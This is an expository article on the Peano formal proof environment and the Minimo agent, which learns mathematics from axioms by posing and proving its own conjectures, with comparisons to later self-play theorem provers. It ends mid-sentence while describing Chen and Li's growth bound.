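# Peano and Minimo: learning formal mathematics from axioms and self-posed conjectures

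## The Peano environment, where each proof step is chosen from a finite list

Peano is a computer language for formal mathematical proofs and an environment in which a program can search for them. Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman built it at Stanford University, where Poesia was Goodman's doctoral student, and described it in *Peano*, a preprint of November 2022. A journal version followed in July 2023. Minimo, short for "Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation", is a learning agent that works inside a later version of Peano. It starts with the axioms of some area of mathematics and an untrained language model, makes up its own conjectures, tries to prove them and trains on the results. Poesia, Broman, Nick Haber and Goodman introduced it in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, a preprint of June 2024 that was presented as a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS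 that December. The Peano language is distinct from the Peano axioms of arithmetic, though a user can write those axioms in it.

The question behind both systems is whether a program could learn mathematics from its axioms the way AlphaZero learned games from their rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It began with random moves, played against itself, and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. McAllester (2020) asked the question about mathematics in *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, and pointed out that someone would first have to define the game's rules and objective. He proposed classification as the objective, which means listing the instances of a concept such as "group" that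 differ in structure. Peano supplies a set of rules, and Minimo later supplied a different kind of objective, in which the agent sets its own problems.

### Propositions as types

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a rule that a computer can check. Textbook proofs leave out most of these steps. Mathematicians who want a computer to check their work write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle. They have checked research-level results this way, including the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing.

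Lean, Coq and Peano all use dependent type theory. In any typed language, each object has a type, such as "natural number", which limits what can be done with it. In a dependent type theory, types can also mention particular objects. For example, there can be a type "n is even" for each natural number n, and an object of the type "4 is even" counts as a proof that 4 is even. So a proposition is a type, and proving it means constructing an object of that type. If the system is sound, nobody can construct an object of the type "3 is even".

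On this reading, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, gives a small example. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one writes a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. Checking a proof is then the same as checking that a program has the right type, a link logicians call the Curry–Howard correspondence.

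Peano's grammar is short. A term can be a name, a function applied to arguments, or a lambda abstraction, which is a function written out on the spot ("given x of type T, return t"). An arrow between input and output marks the type of a function. There are two base types: `type`, to which ordinary types like the natural numbers belong, and `prop`, to which propositions belong. Apart from a few built-in rules for equality, the user declares everything else in a library. Poesia and Goodman (2023), in the journal version of *Peano*, illustrate this with a fragment of arithmetic:

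| Declaration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `nat : type` | There is a type of natural numbers. |
| `z : nat` | Zero is one of them. |
| `succ : [nat -> nat]` | Every number has a successor. |
| `one : nat = (succ z)` | "One" abbreviates the successor of zero. |
| `leq : [nat -> nat -> prop]` | For any two numbers there is a proposition that the first is at most the second. |
| `z_leq_n : [('n : nat) -> (leq z 'n)]` | Axiom: zero is at most any number. |
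| `n_leq_sn : [('n : nat) -> (leq 'n (succ 'n))]` | Axiom: any number is at most its successor. |
| `leq_trans : [(leq 'a 'b) -> (leq 'b 'c) -> (leq 'a 'c)]` | Axiom: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. |

The function `leq` takes any two numbers and returns a proposition, so `(leq one z)`, "one is at most zero", is a valid term of type `prop` even though it is false. The axiom `z_leq_n` instead returns a proof. Applied to `one`, it yields an object of type `(leq z one)`, which is a proof that 0 ≤ 1. No combination of these axioms yields an object of type `(leq one z)`. The difference between stating a proposition and proving it matters for an agent that invents its own conjectures, because the grammar lets it state false propositions as easily as true ones.

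The rules for equality are that anything equals itself, that the two sides of an equation may be swapped, and that `rewrite` may replace one side of a known equation with the other inside a proposition the agent has already proved. The agent has to do arithmetic step by step with these rules. In Lean, addition is usually a recursive procedure that the checker runs, so 1 + 2 = 3 needs no argument. In Peano, addition is just a symbol with two axioms, n + 0 = n and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m). A proof of 1 + 2 = 3 uses the successor axiom twice and the zero axiom once, with equality steps to join them. Poesia and Goodman preferred this because they wanted solutions to show the steps a pupil would write down, but for their algebra exercises they added an `eval` axiom that computes an operation on two known constants in one step.

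### From infinitely many steps to a list

Lean and Coq have no finite list of legal next steps like the one a chess program chooses its move from. A proof assistant keeps track of the objects the user has constructed and the goals still open. A forward step adds an object, and a backward step replaces a goal with other goals that would suffice to prove it. There can be infinitely many steps of either kind. Given zero and the successor function, one forward step in Lean can introduce 1, 2, or 5,000, and a lambda abstraction can have a body of any length. Going backward, a user who applies transitivity to the goal a ≤ c needs some b in between, which could be any expression for a number.

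Earlier researchers often dealt with this by training a model on human-written proofs to propose plausible steps. Poesia and Goodman wanted to do without human proofs, and they wanted every item on the list to be a complete and valid step, even if most of the items lead nowhere. Letting an agent type its proof one character at a time would also give it a finite set of choices, but an untrained agent would almost never type a valid proof and so would have no successes to learn from.

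In Peano, each step applies a single function to objects that already exist. To get from zero to three, an agent applies `succ` three times. It can still construct terms of any depth, but more slowly. Since the library has finitely many functions and the state has finitely many objects, there are finitely many ways to combine them, and types rule out most of these combinations.

Peano finds the permitted steps by a backtracking search. Suppose the state contains three numbers, k, m and n, and two proofs, `h1 : (leq k m)` and `h2 : (leq m n)`, and the agent has chosen the axiom `leq_trans`. The first argument must have the type `(leq 'a 'b)`, where the names with a quote mark are blanks. The program tries to unify the type of each object in the state with this pattern, which means finding values for the blanks that make the two identical. The three numbers fail because their type is `nat`.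 The proof `h1` fits, with `'a` as k and `'b` as m. Substituting these values turns the rest of the axiom into `(leq m 'c) -> (leq k 'c)`, so the next argument must have the type `(leq m 'c)`. Here `h1` fails because its left-hand number is k, not m, while `h2` fits with `'c` as n. No arguments remain, so the program adds a proof of `(leq k n)` to the list. It then backs up and tries `h2` as the first argument, but the second argument would need the type `(leq n 'c)`, and nothing in the state has that type. The list for `leq_trans` therefore has one entry, and once the agent picks it, k ≤ n joins the state.

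How the user words an axiom affects how much work the program has to do. A longer version of transitivity could ask for three numbers first and then the two proofs. It would permit the same conclusions, but the program would start by trying all 27 ways to choose the three numbers from k, m and n. The algebra axioms are also worded to limit the options. Commutativity of addition applies only to a sum a + b that already exists, although a more faithful version would take any two numbers. This restriction keeps the agent from filling the state with equations about sums that are irrelevant to the problem.

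The proof of an ordinary theorem is finished when a program searches the state and finds an object of the type that the agent set out to construct. "Solve for x" is harder to phrase as a proposition because it concerns the form of an equation, so Poesia and Goodman wrote small checkers outside the logic. The checker for equations looks for a proved equality with x on one side and a constant on the other.

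### How far random steps get

The search space is infinite even though each step has a finite list of choices, because proofs can be of any length. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every proposition whether it is valid. Even short proofs are hard to find, because each new object can be used as an argument in later steps, which makes the list of choices longer.

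One exercise in "combining like terms" is to simplify answer = (x + 5) − 3. An associativity axiom gives (x + 5) − 3 = x + (5 − 3). A rewrite substitutes the right-hand side into the original equation, `eval` gives 5 − 3 = 2, and a second rewrite produces answer = x + 2. For an example with the same four moves, Poesia and Goodman multiplied the probabilities of a correct choice at each step and found that an agent choosing at random reaches the solution with probability 9.64 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in a million attempts. This is equivalent to about 32 options per move on average, close to the number of legal moves in an ordinary chess position. Random play gives much less feedback in Peano than in chess, however. Two chess players who move at random still finish their game, and the result provides some information about the moves, whereas random steps in Peano nearly always fail to reach the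 goal and receive no reward.

In Peano, a random agent solves the equation x + 1 = 2 with a probability of about 10⁻¹². In an earlier environment for school exercises, a random agent solves equations of this sort with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly twenty million times as often. The earlier environment keeps only the latest form of the equation. Peano's search is much larger because it keeps everything the agent has derived, since a proof in general may need any of it.

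An agent therefore needs some way to tell promising steps from useless ones. AlphaZero uses a neural network that outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move in the current position, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will end from there. The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves at each branch that have high probability and high value and that it has not yet explored much. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero did not lose a game in a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the champion program of the time, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

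The same setup applies to proofs, where the position is the set of objects and goals, a move is a proof step, and the value estimates whether the agent can complete the proof. Poesia and Goodman's first agent had a learned policy but no value function. On algebra exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy, it mastered simplification but got stuck on equations like x + 1 = 2 until they let it reuse sequences of steps from its earlier solutions as single steps.

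### Gaps in the first version, and Minimo's additions

The 2022 version of Peano allowed only forward steps. In principle this is a minor restriction, since one can mechanically turn a proof with backward steps into one without them, and beginners in algebra work forward anyway. A more serious limitation was that an agent could not construct a lambda abstraction in the middle of a proof. Proving a lemma inline requires one, so a user had to state and prove any lemma separately beforehand. The limitation affected induction most, because proving something for all natural numbers by induction requires a function that turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1, and that function is a lambda abstraction. Poesia and Goodman say in the notes to their code that a person could write such a proof in Peano by hand, but an agent would not find it because the list of available steps never included the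 necessary one.

The logic in *Peano* is also inconsistent, because `type` is itself a term of type `type`. This circularity permits Girard's paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and anyone who derives the paradox can then prove any proposition. Lean and Coq avoid it by arranging types in levels, each of which belongs to the next. The inconsistency probably didn't affect the algebra results, since the paradox requires elaborate functions over types, which an agent with forward steps and the axioms of school algebra cannot construct.

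For Minimo, Poesia and colleagues added an explicit goal to the environment's state, marked each axiom for forward or backward use, and added a step that introduces an assumption. If the goal is "for every n, P(n)", the agent may take an arbitrary n and try to prove P(n). If the goal is "P implies Q", it may assume P and try to prove Q. The agent can now build lambda abstractions, but only one piece at a time, because no single step may contain too much.

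Induction is an axiom, `nat_ind`, which the agent applies backward. Suppose the goal is 0 + n = n for every n. This is not immediate, because the zero axiom covers only n + 0. When the agent applies `nat_ind`, unification matches the property in the axiom to "0 + n = n", and two new goals replace the original. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, follows from the zero axiom. The second is that 0 + n = n implies 0 + succ(n) = succ(n). The agent introduces n, then the assumption 0 + n = n. The successor axiom gives 0 + succ(n) = succ(0 + n), and rewriting with the assumption turns the right-hand side into succ(n), which proves the goal.

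That makes six steps, and each is on the list when the agent needs it. The list is longer than before because it now includes backward moves as well as forward ones, and *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* warns that a finite set of actions can still be too large to search.

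## How Minimo poses conjectures and learns from trying to prove them

Peano gives an agent a list of legal steps but no statement to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* contrasts mathematics with chess, where every game begins from the same position and the rules define a win. The axioms of arithmetic don't specify which proposition to work on. Most learning provers get their problems from people, as exercises or as theorems from a library. Minimo isn't given any problems, so it has to choose its own goals and find its own measure of success.

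Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, call this intrinsic motivation. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) compares it to children's play. Children set themselves challenges and learn from those, while the rewards of adult life are still too remote to teach them anything.

AMIGo is the closest predecessor of Minimo. Its agent moves through a small grid world of rooms, doors and keys. One neural network, the teacher, picks a tile, and another, the student, must change what is on it, for instance by walking onto the tile or opening a door there. The student gets a larger reward the sooner it succeeds. The teacher is rewarded if the student needs at least a threshold number of steps, and penalized if the student succeeds faster or fails. Each time the student reaches ten goals in a row that take longer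 than the threshold, the threshold goes up by one step. The teacher therefore does best by choosing goals near the limit of what the student can do.

Minimo looks for the same middle ground among mathematical statements, where goals are harder to find. Any pair of coordinates on the grid names a tile, but very few strings of symbols form a statement. Many statements are also false, and when a prover fails to prove one, the failure usually doesn't show whether the statement is false or just too hard.

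Computers posed conjectures long before Minimo. Lenat's program AM (1976) began with 115 simple concepts from set theory and 250 hand-written rules of thumb for developing them. One rule was that if a function maps things into an ordered set, the things with extreme values deserve attention. For the function that lists a number's divisors, ordered by the length of the list, this rule picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are essentially the primes. AM went on to conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way. It could not prove this, because Lenat had not designed it to prove anything. He remarked that scientists usually find it easier to tackle a given problem than to propose a new one that is both interesting and manageable. AM used his rules to determine what was interesting, whereas Minimo uses the results of its own proof attempts.

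### Writing well-formed statements

Minimo begins each round of training by generating a batch of conjectures with a language model. The model writes one token (a character or short string of characters) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Because its parameters start out random, it would at first write gibberish without constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens it can draw.

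*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) developed the method that Minimo uses, originally to get large language models to write valid database queries and chart specifications. A program called a completion engine takes the text written so far and returns everything that could come next in a valid output. The model then samples only from tokens that fit. The output is therefore valid, but it can still be wrong. With the largest GPT-3 model, the share of valid chart specifications rose from 67% to 100%, while the share that matched the intended chart rose only from 20% to 25%.

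In Minimo the completion engine enforces Peano's type rules. A conjecture must be a term of type `prop`, and every choice the model makes determines what types the remaining slots can hold. Slightly simplified, the statement "for every n, 0 + n = n" comes about like this:

| Text so far | What the next slot can hold | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | A relation such as `=`, or a variable or assumption that introduces a longer statement | a variable, `'a0` |
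| `[('a0 :` | A type for the variable | `nat` |
| `[('a0 : nat) -> ` | Again a relation, or another variable or assumption | `=` |
| `[('a0 : nat) -> (= ` | Any object that `=` can compare | a sum, `+` |
| `[('a0 : nat) -> (= (+ ` | A number | `z` |
| `[('a0 : nat) -> (= (+ z ` | A number | `'a0` |
| `[('a0 : nat) -> (= (+ z 'a0) ` | A number, because the left side is one | `'a0` |

With the closing brackets, the result is `[('a0 : nat) -> (= (+ z 'a0) 'a0)]`. The model could not have put `nat` inside the sum, because `nat` is a type, not a number, and it could not have used an undeclared variable such as `'a1`. But it could have put `z` in the last slot, which would have given the well-formed but false statement "for every n, 0 + n = 0".

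The type rules allow a conjecture to grow without end. Each `+` opens two new slots for numbers, and an untrained model can keep nesting sums inside sums. Minimo therefore rejects a conjecture that is still unfinished after 150 tokens. The finished statement above has 34 characters, well within the limit. Minimo rejects fewer than 10% of its attempts for length.

### One model for conjecturing and proving

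The model that writes the conjectures also guides the search for their proofs. It is a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a reported 8.45 million parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has about fifteen times as many. Minimo gets both the policy and the value by having its model continue a piece of text, whereas AlphaZero's network has a separate output for each.

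For the policy, the text consists of the word STATE, a description of the known objects and the current goal, and the word POLICY. For each step on Peano's list, Minimo computes the probability that the model would write it next, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. For example, if there were three legal steps with probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, the policy would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

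For the value function, Minimo ends the same description with the word VALUE and compares the probabilities of 1 and 0 as the next token. A high probability for the token 1 is a prediction that the model can complete the proof from this state.

Monte Carlo tree search combines the two as in AlphaZero, with the conjecture as the starting goal. It uses the values of new states to update its estimates for the states above them. When a step such as induction splits the goal in two, the search has to prove both parts. It ends when it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

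A successful search provides training data for both tasks. The steps of the proof are examples of what the policy should choose. The states along the way are examples with value 1, and states on branches that did not lead to the proof are examples with value 0. In the first round the model has no such data, so its scores are close to arbitrary and the search can find little beyond very short proofs.

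### Learning from failed searches

It isn't obvious what to learn from a search that ends without a proof. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had solved a similar problem for robots in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They give the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn from it how to hit that spot. Their algorithm stores each failed attempt a second time, with the goal changed to something the robot did achieve.

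They tested the idea on a simple puzzle in which each move flips one bit in a row of zeros and ones, and the agent must produce a target row. Without relabeling, a standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only for rows of up to 13 bits, because in longer rows it almost never reached the target by chance. With relabeling, it solved the puzzle for rows of up to 50 bits.

This works only if the same actions have the same effects whatever the goal is. Proof steps meet this condition, since a fact derived from the axioms is true no matter what the agent was trying to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* gives the example of a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0, which must fail because the conjecture is false. But the search may use the successor axiom to get 2 + 1 = succ(2 + 0) and the zero axiom to get 2 + 0 = 2, and a rewrite then gives 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo replaces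 the old goal with 2 + 1 = 3 and keeps the steps as a successful proof of it. Because the goal is part of the model's input text, the model learns to take these steps when the goal is 2 + 1 = 3, not 2 + 1 = 0.

Minimo first removes raw steps that the proof doesn't use. For example, the search may have derived 1 + 0 = 1 before proving 2 + 1 = 3, although the proof doesn't need it. If Minimo kept this step, the policy would learn to repeat it, and the longer proof would make the theorem look harder than it is. Minimo also removes duplicates, because different branches of a tree and different searches often reach the same easy facts, which could otherwise dominate the training data.

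The relabeled theorems also train the conjecturer. It should learn to write statements like 2 + 1 = 3, which is well-formed and has a known proof, even though it had originally written something else. One failed search can contain many such theorems, whereas a successful search without relabeling would supply only the model's original conjecture. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses the same idea in a newer system, where the first part of a proof, up to any formula it reaches, becomes a training example for proving that formula.

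Campero and colleagues had pointed out that hindsight relabeling rewards an agent for whatever it reaches, however easy, even late in training. The agent therefore has no incentive to go beyond what it can already do. If Minimo's conjecturer learned to imitate every theorem found in the search trees, most of its conjectures could end up as trivial as 2 + 1 = 3.

### How hard is a theorem?

Minimo therefore measures how difficult each theorem is for its current policy. It computes the log-likelihood of the proof by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to its steps. A lower log-likelihood means a harder theorem.

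As an invented illustration, suppose a proof has three steps, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 when it reaches them. Then

log(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = log(0.01) ≈ −4.6.

An agent that sampled its steps from this policy would find the proof about once in a hundred tries. Suppose that after some training the policy gives the same steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.2, and the log-likelihood rises to about −1.6. The same proof is now much easier for this prover. An appendix to the Minimo paper links the measure to the length of the search, as expected, since a tree search guided by the policy takes longer to reach steps with low probability.

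The measure depends on both the number of steps and how surprising they are. A proof of 25 steps, each with a probability of 0.8, has a log-likelihood of about −5.6, so it would count as harder than the three-step proof in its original form, even though none of its steps is hard to guess.

After each round, Minimo divides the conjectures it has proved by log-likelihood. It labels the 10% with the lowest values "hard", the next 40% "easy", and the remaining 50% "trivial". The model then trains on the labeled statements to learn what each kind looks like, and in the next round Minimo prompts it for "hard" statements. In the first round, the label has no meaning yet because the model is untrained.

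A conjecture needs a proof to count as hard, so the conjecturer cannot succeed by writing false statements or true ones far beyond the prover's reach. AMIGo's penalty for impossible goals serves the same purpose. Minimo compares theorems with each other, whereas AMIGo raises a threshold by one step at a time. As the prover improves, a theorem that was once among the hardest 10% may drop to "easy" or "trivial", and the conjecturer has to find something harder to replace it. But there will always be a hardest 10%, even if the prover learns nothing, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether the conjectures are getting harder in absolute terms.

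### The whole loop

In outline, the algorithm is:

```
model = untrained Transformer
repeat:
    conjectures = well-formed statements from model, prompted for "hard"
    theorems = []
    for c in conjectures:
        tree = tree_search(goal=c, guide=model, budget)
        if tree contains a proof of c:
            add (c, proof) to theorems
        for each other fact f proved in tree:        # hindsight
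            add (f, trimmed proof of f) to theorems
    remove duplicates from theorems
    score each proof by its log-likelihood under model
    label theorems "hard", "easy" or "trivial"
    train model on:
        label -> statement                           # conjecturer
        state and goal -> next proof step            # policy
        state and goal -> 1 or 0                     # value function
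```

Because the searches within a round don't depend on each other, the code published with *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* can spread them over many machines, while a central "teacher" process runs the loop.

Peano checks every step, so every theorem in Minimo's training data follows from the axioms it was given. Without this check, a model that trained on its own answers could learn its mistakes and repeat them with more confidence. Minimo may still learn to search badly or to write dull conjectures.

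Passing the proof checker doesn't show that a theorem was worth proving. Lenat tried to write down what makes a concept interesting, while Minimo selects only for difficulty for its own prover, and a statement can be difficult because it is long and convoluted. Later systems in which a conjecturer and a prover train each other have had the same problem. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with links between those that are similar in meaning. They prove that if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the conjecturer moves through it at random. But they note that in practice conjecturers tend to produce theorems that are artificially complex and not fundamental. They propose having the conjecturer aim to generate diverse theorems.

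## What Minimo learned and how far the results reach

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo on propositional logic, the arithmetic of the natural numbers (including induction), and group theory. Propositional logic deals with statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A group is a set with an operation such as addition, a neutral element, and an inverse for every element. The axioms in the experiments also include commutativity (a · b = b · a), so the results concern abelian groups, which are much simpler than groups in general.

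Each run has five iterations. In each iteration, the agent writes 200 conjectures and searches for a proof of each one, using up to 1,000 expansions of the search tree. A full run therefore produces only 1,000 conjectures. The team repeated the runs with three random seeds and used 288 GPU hours in all, or 12 days on a single GPU, so this is a small experiment by machine learning standards.

### Harder conjectures and a better prover

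Minimo's "hard" label is only relative, so Poesia and colleagues measured progress by saving the policy after each iteration and using the saved policies to score proofs from different iterations.

A made-up example shows how to read the resulting curves. Suppose the first policy assigns an average log-likelihood of −4 to the proofs from iteration 1 and −9 to the proofs from iteration 5. The later theorems must then be harder for that same policy. If the last policy assigns −6 to those same iteration 5 proofs, the prover must have improved.

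The real curves follow this pattern. Later conjectures were harder for a fixed policy, and later policies did better on conjectures they had not yet seen. The gains shrank toward the end, and with only five iterations it is hard to tell whether the agent was improving more slowly or about to stop improving.

The comparison probably makes the later policies look slightly better than they are. A search guided by a late policy found the proofs from iteration 5, so they are the kind of proofs that late policies favor. An early policy might have favored a different proof of the same theorem, which the curves don't count.

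The proofs also got longer:

| Area | Average steps, first to last iteration | Longest proof, first to last iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |
| Abelian groups | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |

These proofs are still short. The induction proof that 0 + n = n is one of the first exercises in formal arithmetic, and it takes six steps in Peano, almost twice the final average for arithmetic.

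### What the failed searches contributed

Poesia and colleagues repeated the experiment without hindsight relabeling, so the agent learned only from proofs of conjectures it had set out to prove. In these runs, the agent ended up proposing easy conjectures.

A shortage of examples is one likely reason. If an agent proves 60 of its 200 conjectures, for example, only six are labeled "hard", and early on even those six have proofs of just a few steps. The conjecturer therefore has very little from which to learn what to produce when Minimo prompts it for a hard conjecture. With hindsight, the failed searches supply many more theorems, and some of these may be harder than any conjecture the agent proved.

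In the arithmetic runs, the share of conjectures that the agent proved fell over the iterations, yet the policy kept improving. This is possible because hindsight lets the agent learn from proofs found in searches that missed their goal. The share may have fallen because the conjectures became too hard for the prover or because more of them were false.

### Theorems that people wrote

An agent that sets its own problems might get better only at those problems. To check, Poesia and colleagues tested the logic and arithmetic agents on theorems from human sources. For logic, they used a list from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. (The paper's main text gives the number of theorems as 35, but the appendix lists 30.) For arithmetic, they used ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game in which players learn Lean by proving basic facts about numbers. The agents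 had 2,000 expansions per theorem, twice the training budget.

In both areas, agents proved more of these theorems after training on their own conjectures. Minimo never trained on the lists, though it could conjecture a short theorem like 0 + n = n on its own. The arithmetic test is also coarse, because it has only ten levels and each additional proof raises the score by ten percentage points.

One of the theorems that Minimo proved is succ(n) + m = succ(n + m). The successor axiom covers only the case where the successor is on the right, n + succ(m), and this theorem extends it to the left. Players of the game need it to prove that a + b = b + a. The proof takes an arbitrary n and applies induction to m. The base case, succ(n) + 0 = succ(n + 0), follows from the zero axiom and a rewrite. By hand, one can do the inductive case in seven steps:

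1. Take an arbitrary m.
2. Assume that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m).
3. Apply the successor axiom to get succ(n) + succ(m) = succ(succ(n) + m).
4. Rewrite the right-hand side with the assumption, which gives succ(n) + succ(m) = succ(succ(n + m)).
5. Apply the successor axiom again to get n + succ(m) = succ(n + m).
6. Swap the two sides of this equation.
7. Use it to rewrite the result of step 4, which gives succ(n) + succ(m) = succ(n + succ(m)).

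Minimo's proof of the inductive case has 12 steps, at least five of which were unnecessary. It is still a real induction proof, and Minimo found it without ever having seen one written by a person.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Minimo's distinctive idea is that the conjecturer should aim for statements at the edge of the prover's ability. Testing that idea would require a comparison with an agent that trains on conjectures chosen without regard to difficulty, such as those from a conjecturer that never learns, but the experiments don't include one. Each additional iteration brings more practice as well as harder conjectures, and practice alone might account for some of the progress on Kleene's theorems.

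### Harder by getting longer

The main weakness of the results is the quality of the conjectures. Chen and Li point out that Minimo's conjecturer tends to write longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones.

The difficulty measure encourages this, since extra steps make a proof count as harder, and the simplest way to get more steps is to write a statement with more parts. In a commutative group with neutral element 1, the statement x · 1 = x is an axiom. Proving ((x · 1) · 1) · 1 = x takes three uses of that axiom, and more ones can be added up to the length limit. A mathematician would be more interested in a short statement whose proof from the axioms takes some thought, such as (x · y)⁻¹ = x⁻¹ · y⁻¹, which says that the inverse of a product is the product of the inverses.

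Once the policy has learned to remove ones, the padded statements become easier and drop out of the "hard" group. But there are many other ways to pad a statement. Minimo also has no library of proved theorems, so it starts every proof from the axioms, which makes deep theorems harder to prove than they need to be.

### The same loop with a pretrained model

Minimo's size and lack of prior knowledge might explain these limits. By 2026, large models pretrained on human writing were doing far more advanced mathematics than Minimo, which has found theorems only in elementary topics. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that AI systems solved most of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof within a week of its release. Axiom Math's prover leads lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public ranking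 for hard problems in Lean, with 264 problems solved.

But pretraining doesn't remove the problem with the conjectures. In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover), Dong and Ma (2025) ran a loop much like Minimo's on a language model that could already write Lean proofs. Lean has no finite list of next steps, so the model writes whole proofs as text and Lean checks them. Without constrained decoding, the model also has to get the grammar of its conjectures right on its own.

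STP's conjecturer starts from a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. For instance, from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced the harder statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, provided that the proof used the lemma.

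The main run had 48 iterations, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. Over the run, STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems that serves as its training set. The best earlier result was about 13%, from a system that trained on its own successful proofs but wrote no conjectures. The best possible score is well below 100%, because many of the statements are faulty translations or false. Dong and Ma estimate it at between 38.7% and 68.5%, based on a sample of 20 unproved statements. The final model also proved 65% of a standard test set of high-school competition problems, with up to 3,200 attempts at each, but only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

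A second experiment, in the proof assistant Isabelle, shows why the conjectures help. At one point in training, the model made 2.5 million attempts at the problems it had not yet solved, and only 131 succeeded, which gave it almost nothing to learn from. But it proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. Minimo also gets training examples from failed searches, through hindsight relabeling. Dong and Ma argue that this speeds up training but doesn't improve the performance the model can eventually reach, because the relabeled statements are most likely easier than the problems in the original dataset.

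Their run had about ten times as many iterations as Minimo's, and they needed two safeguards to keep the conjectures useful. The first, which they call an elegancy filter, divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and removes the conjectures in the lowest fifth. This should catch long statements with short proofs, like the padded ones in the group example. The second safeguard gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved problems in the dataset, so that the conjecturer doesn't settle on a single topic. Some strange statements still get through. One of the examples Dong and Ma print is the statement that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1. It is true, but the remainder is normally 0, and they concede that nobody would put such a statement in a dataset.

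### What happens without the safeguards

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for longer and removed parts of it one at a time. They wanted to solve as many of a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems as possible with a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly 800 times the size of Minimo's. The loop uses three copies of the model: a solver, a conjecturer and a guide. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer writes an easier, related one, and the guide scores it for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a measure of the new problem's difficulty.

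When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer learned to score well on difficulty alone by writing long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems took this form, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements, which gave it more training material, but this did not help it with the real problems. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the curves that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems and the version without a guide 65.5%. The gap is modest, and they advise caution about any difference below 1.1 points.

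They also compared a frozen conjecturer with one that learned, a kind of comparison that the Minimo experiments lack. The solver did better with the frozen conjecturer than when it trained on the fixed problems alone, but worse than with the conjecturer that learned. It soon mastered everything the frozen conjecturer was likely to write. This is some evidence for Minimo's basic idea that the solver and conjecturer should improve together.

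In another of their variants, which is closer to Minimo, the conjecturer saw no target problem and earned its reward only for difficulty. It wrote many problems that were hard for the solver, but the solver did no better on the real problems than it did without any conjectures. I don't think this result is enough to conclude that difficulty is useless as a guide.

Their solver was already a trained Lean prover, and they tested it on problems from a particular collection. Minimo starts untrained, so early practice on almost any theorem can teach it how the axioms work.

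The guide depends on a model that can already judge, to some degree, whether a problem is clean and relevant. An agent that starts from axioms lacks this ability. *CompassPlay*, a system from September 2026, replaces this judgment with a calculation. It rewards a conjecture if training on it would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on the proof of a related theorem that the solver has already proved.

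### When self-play can keep growing

The experiments don't show whether such a loop could keep finding new theorems indefinitely. Chen and Li give conditions under which it could. They link two theorems in a network if every prover of a certain kind has a similar chance of proving either one. The conjecturer moves from a known theorem to a random theorem linked to it. Since the prover is good at proving the first theorem, it has a fair chance of proving the second, and after enough attempts it will usually have a proof to train on.

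How fast this spreads depends on the shape of the network. Suppose the theorems form a single long chain. Any 1,000 consecutive theorems then have only two links to the rest, one at each end, and progress is slow. In a tree that branches at every point, a large share of the links always lead to something new. The condition that Chen and Li impose is that for any finite set of theorems, the links that lead out of the set make up at least a fixed fraction, 1/κ, of all the links its members have. They prove that after t iterations, with high probability, the number of theorems within the prover's ability is at least

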